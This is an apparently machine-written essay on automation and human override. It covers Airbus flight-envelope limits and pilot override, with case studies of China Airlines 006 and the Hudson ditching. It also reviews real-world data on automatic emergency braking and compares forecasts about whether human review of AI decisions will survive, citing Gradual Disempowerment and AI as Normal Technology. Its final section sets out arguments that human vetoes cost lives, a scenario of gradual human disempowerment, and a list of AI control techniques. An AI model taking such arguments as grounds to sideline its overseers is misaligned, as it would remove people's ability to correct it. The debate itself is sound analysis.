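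The joke reflects an argument about what designers can foresee. Airbus's software includes a control law for abnormal attitudes, which takes over if the aircraft ends up far outside its normal envelope. Rogers saw this as an admission that an aircraft can leave the envelope despite the limits. Severe wake turbulence from another aircraft could roll an airliner past its limits, for example, because they restrict only what the pilot can command. If the aircraft enters a state the engineers did not plan for, their estimate of the best response may also be wrong. When asked, Lauber conceded that there were probably circumstances the designers might not have foreseen.

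Rogers proposed a modest remedy, a switch on the stick that would raise the limit from 2.5 to 3 g with one press and to 3.5 g with a second. Other manufacturers had already provided overrides. On the MD-90, pilots could push the throttles through a bar to get emergency thrust, and on two regional jets they could disconnect the device that pushes the nose down to prevent a stall.

Lauber replied that another half g might take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a stall, and that there were no data on which to base training for such a button. His first objection is weaker than it seems. The airliner in the example above cannot reach 3 g below about 260 knots without stalling, but the angle-of-attack protection is separate from the load factor limit and could stay on. Rogers's switch would then give the pilot the extra half g at high speed and nothing extra at low speed. The objection about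 training is stronger. Most pilots would never use the switch in their careers, and any who did would need it within about a second, so without practice it is likely to be useless or to go wrong.

Charles Billings, a physician who studied cockpit automation for NASA, stated the pilots' position in its most general form, which he called human-centred automation. He argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. To command effectively, they have to be involved, which means knowing what the automation is doing, and the automation has to be predictable enough for them to monitor. For much the same reasons, McDaniel wanted fighter pilots to be able to override every automatic function.

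The argument for pilot override is that nobody should be held responsible for an outcome he was prevented from changing, so it would apply even if hard limits saved more lives. Airbus also holds that pilots are ultimately responsible for the flight, so the two sides differ over how much authority that responsibility requires. Lauber compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which take fine control of the wheels away from the pilot and stop the aircraft better than he could. Rogers answered that the pilot can turn the anti-skid off.

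The comparison with anti-lock brakes fits stall protection quite well. The brakes keep a tire near its maximum grip, the protection keeps a wing near its maximum lift, and a person who overrides either will nearly always get less. The comparison fits the load factor limit badly, because the structure still has strength in reserve at 2.5 g, and engineers chose that figure in advance, without knowing whether a pilot might one day have a reason to use the reserve. One could therefore consistently support a hard limit on angle of attack and a soft one on load factor.

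A computer with bad data may also apply its limits when nothing is wrong, as happened to Qantas Flight 72 in 2008. Such faults are a separate problem from Rogers's complaint, which applies even when the automation works as designed.

### China Airlines Flight 006

The critics' favourite example is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP bound for Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. It was cruising over the Pacific at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power and the thrust from the other three pushed it to one side. As the speed fell, the autopilot compensated with more and more left aileron until it reached its limit. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. It fell some 31,000 feet in about two minutes before the crew regained control at around 9,000 feet and landed safely.

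Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985* reports that the recorders measured 4.8 g and 5.1 g during the dive. These loads were about twice what the aircraft was designed to carry in service and well above the 3.8 g at which its structure might have failed. Large parts of the horizontal tail tore off, and the wings and landing gear were damaged. The crew still climbed back to 27,000 feet and diverted to San Francisco.

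ALPA's supporters conclude that a pilot held to 2.5 g would have died. The case shows that an airliner can survive more than its official limit, but it is much weaker evidence that the crew needed the extra load. The load peaked at 30,552 feet and again at 19,083 feet, but the aircraft kept falling, and the crew did not recover until some 10,000 feet below the second peak.

The crew also had plenty of height in which to recover. Under the pull-up formula used earlier for the F-16, an aircraft in a vertical dive at 250 m/s needs about 3,250 m, or 10,700 feet, to level out at 2.5 g. A pull-up begun at 19,083 feet would therefore have ended above 8,000 feet. This calculation is idealised and assumes the crew knows which way is up, which this crew apparently did not for most of the dive. Critics would have a better example in a similar dive that started at 15,000 feet, where there would be less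 height to recover.

Airbus replies that one of its aircraft would not have entered the dive. Lauber said that on a four-engined Airbus such as the A340, the low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed. He described the whole idea of the design as keeping aircraft out of situations that require more than 2.5 g. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. This finding gives Lauber some support, because low-speed protection directly addresses that sequence of events.

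However, the reply applies only to upsets that begin with the aircraft slowing down while its computers are working properly. It doesn't cover Rogers's example of wake turbulence or an upset that follows the loss of normal law. In those cases, the aircraft is already in the dive, so it is too late for prevention.

### The Hudson River landing

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and about three and a half minutes later the captain landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries. The landing is useful evidence about Airbus's limits because the angle-of-attack protection was working throughout the last seconds, the recorders were running, and the NTSB examined what the protection did.

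The protections still worked partly because of the captain. About ten seconds after the birds struck, he started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity. The checklist for a double engine failure put this step much later, and the crew never reached it. The NTSB concluded that starting the unit kept the aircraft in normal law. The automatic stall protection therefore depended on the captain departing from the written procedure.

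The captain then flew more slowly than he intended. During the last 200 feet, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed it would normally let a crew select. The NTSB attributed this partly to workload and stress. The aircraft had a spoken low-speed warning, but the ground proximity alerts, which sounded repeatedly during the descent, took priority and probably kept it silent.

From 150 feet down to the water, the aircraft was in its angle-of-attack protection mode. Below 100 feet, the captain pulled back progressively to raise the nose and soften the landing, and he held the stick fully back for the last two seconds, but the aircraft did not respond fully. The protection sets a maximum angle, and it can also weaken the pilot's nose-up commands before the aircraft reaches it. The aircraft touched the water at an angle of attack between 13 and 14 degrees, below its limit of 17.5.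 According to Airbus's simulation, the system had worked as designed.

The aircraft was descending at 12.5 feet per second (3.8 m/s) when it hit, and the rear fuselage broke open. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US aviation regulator's account of the accident, bluntly blames the protection, which it says "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose just before touchdown. The NTSB more carefully traced the hard landing to the captain's low speed, which produced the high angle of attack and made the flare difficult. It noted that about 3.5 degrees of angle-of-attack margin went unused, but that the protection had let the captain pull fully back without any risk of a stall. It recommended teaching Airbus pilots that the aircraft may weaken their inputs in this mode, which Airbus's training did not cover.

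This gives both sides some support. At 50 feet, with no engines and too little speed, a stall could have dropped the aircraft onto the river, and the pilot did what Airbus says a pilot in trouble should do. But when he most wanted lift, a feature he had not been told about kept the wing from giving him all it could. A pilot without the protection might have used the remaining 3.5 degrees well, or might have gone past them. The NTSB's other tests suggest that he would have struggled either way. In 12 simulated ditchings, only one pilot, an Airbus test pilot, matched the shallow descent that Airbus had assumed when it certified the aircraft for landing on water.

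The Hudson case therefore concerns whether the pilot can reach the limit, a narrower question than whether the limit should be hard or soft. A designer can keep the hard limit on angle of attack and still let the pilot go all the way up to it.

### Loss of control by aircraft generation

Single accidents can't show how often each design saves lives or leads to deaths, so the overall accident record is also relevant. Airbus' annual report, *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), divides Western-built jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and better navigation, and the fourth, from 1988, introduced fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection.

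Loss of control in flight has been the biggest cause of fatal accidents over the last 20 years. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for the third generation, and the rate of loss-of-control accidents that destroy the aircraft is 89% lower. The fourth generation has made more than 293 million flights and had no fatal loss-of-control accident in the last decade. Airbus's chart shows a third-generation rate of about 0.06 per million flights over that decade. Fourth-generation aircraft made around 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so they probably made well over 100 million in the decade. At the third generation's rate, that many flights would have led to six or more fatal accidents, so luck is very unlikely to explain why there were none.

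It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the protections. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture, as well as technology, for the long decline in accidents. Older aircraft also tend to fly for different airlines and on different routes. The generations are also not sorted purely by age. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 but counts as third-generation because Boeing developed it from a 1960s design.

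Accidents in which aircraft run off the runway offer a rough check, because envelope protection does little to prevent them. The fatal rate for these accidents is 60% lower in the fourth generation than in the third. If that 60% measured everything else that is better about the newer aircraft and their operators, the loss-of-control rate without the protections would have fallen to 40% of its third-generation level. It fell to 9%, so the protections would account for a further drop of about three quarters. The comparison is crude, because some newer aircraft also have systems that warn of runway overruns, which may explain part of the 60%. But it suggests that the protections do a lot of good, though less than the full drop implies.

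None of this shows that hard limits are better than soft ones, which pilots can override. The fourth generation includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, as well as every Airbus from the A320 onwards. Airbus flew 79% of the generation's flights in 2025, so its aircraft dominate the average, but the figures compare aircraft that have envelope protection of either kind with aircraft that mostly lack it.

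A fair comparison would need loss-of-control rates for Airbus and Boeing fly-by-wire aircraft of similar size and age, flown by similar airlines on similar routes. Even then, data from the last decade would not help much, because neither Airbus's fourth-generation aircraft, with hard limits, nor Boeing's, with soft limits, had a fatal loss-of-control accident. Researchers would have to count something more common than crashes, such as how often crews reach a limit, how quickly they reach it, and how often Boeing pilots exceed it and turn out to have been right.

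## Automatic emergency braking and the crashes it prevents

Rear-end car crashes, unlike fatal airliner accidents, are so common that researchers can measure fairly precisely how often automatic emergency braking prevents them. Cars with the system run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. The benefit for pedestrians is much smaller, and it may disappear on dark roads.

### From detection to full braking

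The system monitors the road with cameras, radar or both. Cameras identify objects well, while radar measures distance and speed directly and works in the dark. Software tracks each object over several measurements to estimate how it is moving and whether it is in the car's path. Taking more measurements filters out stray readings but takes longer, and a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 m every tenth of a second.

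For each object in its path, the system calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. In one of NHTSA's standard tests, a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) comes up behind another doing 20 mph (32 km/h), so it closes at 40 km/h, or 11.2 m/s. When the gap is 30 m, the time to collision is 2.7 s. As it shrinks, the system goes through three stages:

1. It warns the driver. IIHS, a research body funded by US insurers, gives points in its tests for warnings at least 2.1 s before impact, according to Autobody News' *Automakers Improve Automatic Emergency Braking, But Gaps Remain*. In this example, the gap is then 23.5 m.
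2. If the driver brakes too gently, it adds the missing brake force.
3. If the driver does nothing, it brakes by itself, up to the full force available.

The car only has to slow to the speed of the vehicle ahead. Braking at 0.8 g, as in the earlier stopping-distance example, it needs 8 m of the gap, so the last moment to brake is 0.7 s before the two would collide. In general, the last moment to brake is when the time to collision equals the closing speed divided by twice the deceleration, so it comes earlier at higher closing speeds.

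| Closing speed | Last moment for full braking | Time the driver has after a warning at 2.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.7 s before impact | 1.4 s |
| 70 km/h | 1.2 s before impact | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.8 s before impact | 0.3 s |

A driver who takes 1.5 s to react to the warning is slightly late at 40 km/h and far too late at 100 km/h.

### Braking late or braking for nothing

A driver can also avoid a crash by steering, which takes almost the same time at any speed. Moving 2 m sideways at about half a g takes roughly 0.9 s. Below a closing speed of about 50 km/h, the last moment to steer comes before the last moment to brake, so the system can wait until it is too late to steer clear and then brake with little risk of interrupting a manoeuvre.

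Above 50 km/h, a driver can still steer around an obstacle after it is too late to avoid it by braking. A driver who is closing on a slow lorry at 100 km/h and is about to change lanes looks the same, 1.8 s before impact, as one who has fallen asleep. If the system brakes at that point, it will sometimes brake hard for a driver who was about to steer clear. If it waits until 0.9 s, it will rarely brake unnecessarily, but the car will hit the lorry with a closing speed of about 70 km/h. Indicators, steering movements and the camera's view of the lane markings help the system predict what the driver intends, but designers still have to choose between more unnecessary braking and more late braking.

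NHTSA's rule does not prescribe when the brakes come on or how hard, so manufacturers decide. When the agency tested three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which they started braking varied by at least 0.15 s. A car moving at 40 km/h travels 1.7 m in 0.15 s.

The system monitors the pedals and steering wheel so that the driver can override the braking. It typically treats a hard press on the accelerator or a sharp turn of the wheel as a sign that the driver is awake and has a plan. The pressure or steering required varies between manufacturers. The United Nations regulation that European countries apply to cars requires a way for the driver to interrupt the braking. This override has the same weakness as the F-16 pilot's cancel switch, because a driver who stamps on the wrong pedal in a panic can look to the system like one who is accelerating out of danger.

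### How the technology spread

In the United States, carmakers fitted automatic emergency braking before any law required it. In 2016, 20 carmakers, which held more than 99% of the light-vehicle market according to JD Supra, promised to make it standard on nearly all their vehicles by 2022. The pledge covered braking for other vehicles but not for pedestrians. By the end of 2023, all 20 had fitted the system to at least 95% of their vehicles, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

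The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 required automatic braking for other vehicles on newly approved car models from July 2022 and on all new cars from July 2024. It required braking for pedestrians and cyclists on newly approved models from July 2024 and on all new cars from July 2026.

Such rapid adoption makes the benefit harder to measure, because researchers soon run out of new cars without the system to compare with.

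### Half as many rear-end crashes

The largest study comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation. For *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine carmakers supplied records of the features in 98 million vehicles. MITRE matched these with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states from 2016 to 2023 and found 7.7 million of the vehicles in the crash reports, 2.1 million of them in the types of crash the features are meant to prevent.

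The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they estimated exposure to traffic from crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. They assumed that a car's own automatic brakes don't affect how often this happens. Cars with automatic braking hit another vehicle from behind in 115,248 crashes and were hit from behind in 364,432, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was therefore 58% lower for cars with automatic braking.

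That figure is too high, because newer cars crash less often for other reasons too. After adjusting for model year, driver, weather, road and type of vehicle, PARTS estimated a reduction of 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. For model years 2020 onwards, it had too few cars without the system, so it assumed the earlier trend among such cars had continued. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

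The study cannot show whether automatic braking causes cars to be struck from behind, because its method assumes that it doesn't. If a car brakes hard for no reason and the vehicle behind hits it, the study counts the crash as a sign of more exposure to traffic, which makes the system look better. The effect is probably small. If automatic braking caused 5% more of these crashes, the true reduction would be about 46% instead of 49%.

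A second report, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), estimated the effect by severity from the same data. The table shows the reductions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "Other road users" are pedestrians, cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. For them, the first row covers only crashes with a reported injury.

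| Severity | Rear-end crashes | Crashes with other road users |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

The reduction in rear-end crashes is smallest for the most severe ones. PARTS suggests that these more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle. Another likely reason is that severe crashes more often involve hitting a motorcycle or a medium or heavy truck, and PARTS found that the systems worked less well against these vehicles. Passenger vehicles are struck in 97% of all rear-end crashes, but in about 43% of fatal ones a passenger vehicle hits a motorcycle or a medium or heavy truck, according to IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention*.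 PARTS could not reliably estimate the effect on deaths alone.

The system also prevented fewer rear-end crashes in the dark, in bad weather and on curves. PARTS found no statistically significant reduction among heavy-duty pickups. In October 2026, IIHS reported that these pickups and cargo vans lag behind passenger vehicles in front crash prevention.

Carmakers supplied the data and helped direct the research, so an outside check is useful. F&I Magazine's *Automatic brakes cut crashes, studies say* reports that IIHS used a different measure, crashes per registered vehicle, and found 43% fewer rear-end crashes among pickups with automatic braking. The two results are close, which makes a large effect on rear-end crashes hard to doubt.

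### Pedestrians and dark roads

The estimates for pedestrians differ much more. IIHS found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 30% fewer with injuries (*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, 2022), while PARTS found a reduction of only about 9%.

The IIHS researchers studied models that offered the system as an option, so they could compare otherwise similar cars. The abstract of *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* describes two methods, crash rates per insured vehicle year and a comparison with an unrelated type of crash, much as in the PARTS study. The researchers analysed nearly 1,500 crashes involving 2017–2020 models, according to SlashGear's *Tougher Auto-Braking Test May Send Automakers Back To The Drawing Board*. PARTS had about 17,000 crashes, but these included crashes with cyclists and scooter riders, whom early systems may not have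 recognised.

The PARTS estimate also depends heavily on its adjustments, which remove about two thirds of the 26% reduction in the raw counts. For rear-end crashes, they remove about a sixth of the raw reduction. The benefit for pedestrians is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

IIHS found no difference between cars with the system and cars without it at night on roads without streetlights. The study also found no effect where the speed limit was above 50 mph (80 km/h) or when the car was turning, according to Carscoops. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). The systems that halved rear-end crashes therefore did little in the conditions where many pedestrians die. PARTS did not detect a difference between light and dark for pedestrians, but its sample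 was too small to rule one out.

These results describe older cars, and newer ones do better in tests. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that in night-time tests by the motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided 60% of pedestrian impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019. But high-visibility clothing, which helped some systems, stopped others from detecting the pedestrian at all. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* describes a similar problem, which matters most for road workers.

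US pedestrian deaths fell more in the first half of 2025 than in any year since the association of state highway safety offices began tracking them 15 years earlier. The association's report did not directly attribute the drop to any cause, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), so the drop is weak evidence that automatic braking prevents these deaths.

### Test results at higher speeds

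IIHS stopped testing automatic braking at 12 and 25 mph (about 20 and 40 km/h) in 2022 because nearly every vehicle earned the top rating, according to *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025). The replacement test runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph (50, 60 and 70 km/h) and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. Above a certain speed, a driver can still avoid a crash by steering after it is too late to avoid it by braking. The old test speeds were all below that threshold, and the new ones are all at or above it.

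At first, fewer than a third of the SUVs tested did well, Automotive Dive reports. Less than a year later, 22 of 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating, according to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Make Big Strides in Front Crash Prevention*. In tests at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run rose from 10% for model year 2023 to 56% for 2024. In November 2024, NHTSA cited this increase as evidence that carmakers could meet its standard by 2029.

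In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the requirement until 2031. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reported that in preliminary tests, 2025 models still did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. This doesn't contradict the IIHS result, because the standard includes tests at up to 100 km/h, where a car needs twice the braking distance it needs at 70 km/h and must start braking about half a second earlier.

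Performance in track tests carries over to the road to some extent. PARTS found that car models that had failed NHTSA's braking tests prevented fewer real crashes than the average model with automatic emergency braking. But its data end with model year 2023, so the study doesn't measure how many crashes the improvement in 2024 prevented.

### What the system is better than

For the rear-end crashes that researchers counted, drivers with automatic braking had a lower crash rate than drivers without it. Every car with automatic braking in the PARTS study also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit comes from drivers who heard the warning and braked themselves.

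A braking system that halves a driver's crash rate could still crash far more often than the driver if it worked alone. Suppose a driver comes up behind slower traffic a million times and fails to brake in time on ten of them. If the system prevents five of the ten crashes, it halves the crash rate, although it fails in half the emergencies it faces. Without the driver, it would have to handle all million approaches, and if it missed only one in a thousand, it would crash a thousand times, a hundred times as often as the driver alone. These numbers are invented, but real drivers also deal with nearly every hazard before the system has to act, so it can reduce crashes by handling only some of the rest.

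No study of automatic braking, however large, can show that a machine drives better than the person it would replace. That requires comparing human drivers with vehicles that drive themselves the whole way. A comparison IIHS published in July 2026 found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers.

The braking studies also do not test whether the driver should be able to override the system. PARTS knew which cars were built with automatic braking, but not whether it was switched on, whether it activated or whether the driver cancelled it. The data would show the same equipment for a driver who steered around an obstacle after the brakes came on and for one who cancelled the braking and crashed.

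## Two forecasts of what happens when AI outperforms people

Forecasters disagree about what would happen to human review if an AI system made a life-critical decision with a lower error rate than people across all the cases researchers have counted. Some expect review to disappear because keeping it would cause deaths, cost money or both. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control for decades, though mostly without checking each decision.

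### When a veto costs lives

One argument against human review is that it can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, while people deciding alone would get 300 wrong. A reviewer now checks every decision and can veto it. She catches 60 of the 100 errors, but she also vetoes 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 198 errors. With the 40 she missed, the total is 238, which is fewer than people would make alone but more than twice as many as the system would make alone. If each error kills one person, adding her review causes 138 more deaths than letting the system decide alone.

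To break even, she can veto at most 60 correct decisions, or one in 165. If the next version of the system makes only ten errors and she still catches 60% of them, she can make at most six wrong vetoes, or about one in 1,700. As the system improves, she has to make fewer wrong vetoes to break even. High stakes don't strengthen the case for her review, because they make each wrong veto more harmful. On this argument, removing review would save the most lives in the fields where people now insist on it most.

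Insurers and courts could then discourage human review without any new law. The system's log would record each time a person overruled a correct decision. An insurer could use the log to estimate what overrides cost, and charge more where staff often overrule the system. If a patient died after an override, the family's lawyer could use the log to ask why the hospital allowed it.

American courts have faulted an industry's normal practice before. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugs lost their barges in a storm, and an appeals court held the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time. Faulting an unnecessary veto would go further than faulting a missing radio, though, and a jury may be readier to forgive a person who was trying to help.

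Whether human review adds errors depends on how often the reviewer's vetoes are right, not on the 300 errors that people make alone. If she steps in only when she is nearly certain, and vetoes just 20 correct decisions, the total falls to 60 errors, fewer than the machine makes alone. Evidence that a machine outperforms people therefore doesn't prove that human review causes deaths. Showing that requires counting the vetoes and finding out how many were right, which the large studies of automatic braking could not do for drivers who cancelled the braking.

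In chess, human help eventually stopped improving a computer's play. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. He argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, estimates that the human partner became useless around 2013. By then, a player who overruled the computer would usually have chosen a worse move.

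### Competition instead of casualties

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment*, based on competitive pressure. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. One step is the loss of human oversight. As AI comes to make better and faster decisions about investment, supplies and the use of resources, firms that keep strict human oversight will be at a "significant competitive disadvantage". AI labour will also probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee".

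They expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI is about to take over. In human review, this would make the forecast partly self-fulfilling. A hospital that expects to drop its reviewers in five years has little reason to train new ones, and poorly trained reviewers veto less accurately, which strengthens the case for dropping them.

Governments face the same pressure, because a state that relies on people for defence or administration may fall behind one that does not. Oversight boards might remain but struggle to control the systems that carry out policy, and their reviews might depend on more AI.

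Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other measures, rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. The economies of countries that keep such rules may also fall behind those of countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, who write in a study of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

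This is a warning, whereas the arithmetic of vetoes is a recommendation. Competition could also remove a reviewer whom the arithmetic supports keeping, because she is slow and expensive even though her vetoes save lives. But competition is weakest where review matters most, since airlines and hospitals need licences and can't drop a safety practice whenever a rival does.

The forecast also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes this and other gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

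### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had large effects, but only over decades. New AI methods can appear suddenly, but they have little effect until companies turn them into products and organisations change how they work.

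They expect this to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, because developers find it hard to foresee how more complex models will fail.

Their example of such a failure is a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

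The sepsis tool is also a good reason to doubt the arithmetic above, which assumes we know the machine makes 100 errors. Anyone who had removed the doctors' review because of Epic's internal figures would have wrongly believed that the tool was better than the doctors.

Driving shows how slowly such evidence builds up. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction but took over two decades, because developers could put only as many cars on the road as was safe at each stage. Regulators slow adoption further, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow adoption will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks.

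*AI is Not Normal Technology* allows that the "normal technology" view might be "completely right about diffusion". It objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and not about AI, and is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in 50 years. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it weakens the forecast about review less, because institutions decide whether to keep reviewers.

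### Control without checking every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor call having a person approve each decision an extreme form of oversight that usually destroys most of the benefit of automation. In their view, either the reviewer becomes a "rubber stamp" or a less safe system without a reviewer wins the market. They agree with Kulveit and colleagues almost entirely on this point.

In this forecast, unlike the other, people have many other ways to keep control. Most of these come from engineering and computer security, and some are familiar from the F-16.

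| Technique | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | People assess the system before it enters service and at intervals afterwards | Test crews flew 1,670 automatic recoveries in the F-16 |
| Monitoring | People watch for unexpected behaviour and step in only when it occurs | Staff get an alert when a system's error rate rises |
| Fail-safe | The system goes into a safe state when it malfunctions | The F-16 system does not pull up if its data are unreliable |
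| Circuit breaker | Operation stops automatically beyond a set threshold | Markets halt trading, as under the curbs that followed the 2010 Flash Crash |
| Restricted permissions | The system can reach only what its task requires | The F-16 system can fly a recovery but cannot choose a target |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that the code meets its specification | Engineers prove that a program never commands more than a set load |

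They add that designers can make actions reversible or build systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that keeping control this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. This approach would not require the AI to share human values, because the limits are outside the AI.

Several of these techniques need someone to write down in advance what counts as failure. That is easy for a ground collision system, which must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground and must not pull up when there is no danger. But people disagree about which patient should get the last intensive-care bed, so a system that makes that decision has no agreed specification to prove its code against and no obvious threshold for a circuit breaker. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this. They expect specifying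 tasks to become a larger share of human work, and they admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, even though this reduces safety.

### From narrow tasks to open-ended judgment

Both sides accept that a machine can act alone in a narrow task. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nuclear reactor control, where automated tools handle the parts that are too fast for people, and people control the overall system. Kulveit and colleagues point out that past automation took over tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. People who use a calculator still have to know what to calculate, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgment as well.

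Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will outperform people by much at most such judgments. They argue that computers won at chess because it rewards fast calculation, and that few real tasks do. In many other tasks, they say, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already near that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

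If they are right, the argument from vetoes does not apply in these fields, because a machine that is barely better than people gives insurers and courts little basis to act. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that both predictions are already false or soon will be. It gives a counterexample in which speed was not the obstacle. People plateaued at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins, and then the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, so people had apparently mistaken their own limit for a natural one.

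This is good evidence that nobody can tell from human performance alone how much room for improvement is left. But scientists can check a predicted protein shape in the laboratory, so the success does not show that AI will do as well where nobody can check the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast doesn't rest entirely on human ability. Narayanan noted in a talk that the number of radiologists was projected to grow, although no one had identified anything radiologists did better than AI.

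Scott Alexander, a blogger and contributor to the AI 2027 scenario, makes the most sweeping objection. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he and his colleagues attribute their biggest disagreement to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They expect this to begin within two to ten years and to produce models that make any list of things AI can't do irrelevant.

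Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their *Guide* that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology, such as the time it takes to test a product or change a law. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. Even then, someone would have to give a far more capable machine authority, so the disagreement about capability becomes one about whether institutions would refuse to do so.

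### Whether institutions would hold

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for this comes from earlier races to cut safety costs. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed this way until regulation forced them to bear the costs of their own accidents. Self-driving cars followed a similar pattern. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was known for its lax safety culture.

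These cases support the claim that institutions can punish unsafe companies, but they are much weaker evidence that institutions protect human control. Waymo's cars have no driver either, and the insurers' research institute found in 2026 that they crash far less often than human drivers. If regulators, insurers and courts all do their work well and care only about the number of deaths, they may remove the human reviewer themselves. Review will last only if an institution values it for some other reason, such as accountability or distrust of the numbers.

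Liability can either preserve human review or discourage it. According to the *Guide*, malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation keep doctors from handing their decisions to chatbots. At present, a doctor who follows an AI's bad advice is probably in more trouble than one who ignores its good advice. The forecast that human review will disappear depends on this reversing, which could happen without new legislation if courts come to treat agreement with the machine as the normal standard of care.

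Narayanan and Kapoor also say that institutions failed with social media, where companies raced to make their feeds more engaging and regulators were slow to act. They explain that people can trace a plane crash to a faulty product fairly easily, but can hardly ever trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A system that misjudges one patient in a thousand seems closer to social media, because each death it causes looks like an ordinary death.

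Kulveit and colleagues think the pressure will weaken the institutions themselves. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did. Paul Ohm, a law scholar who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, accepts their general view but has a similar worry. He thinks they rely too heavily on society's resilience, its ability to absorb harm and recover, and pay too little attention to how AI strengthens companies that are already too powerful.

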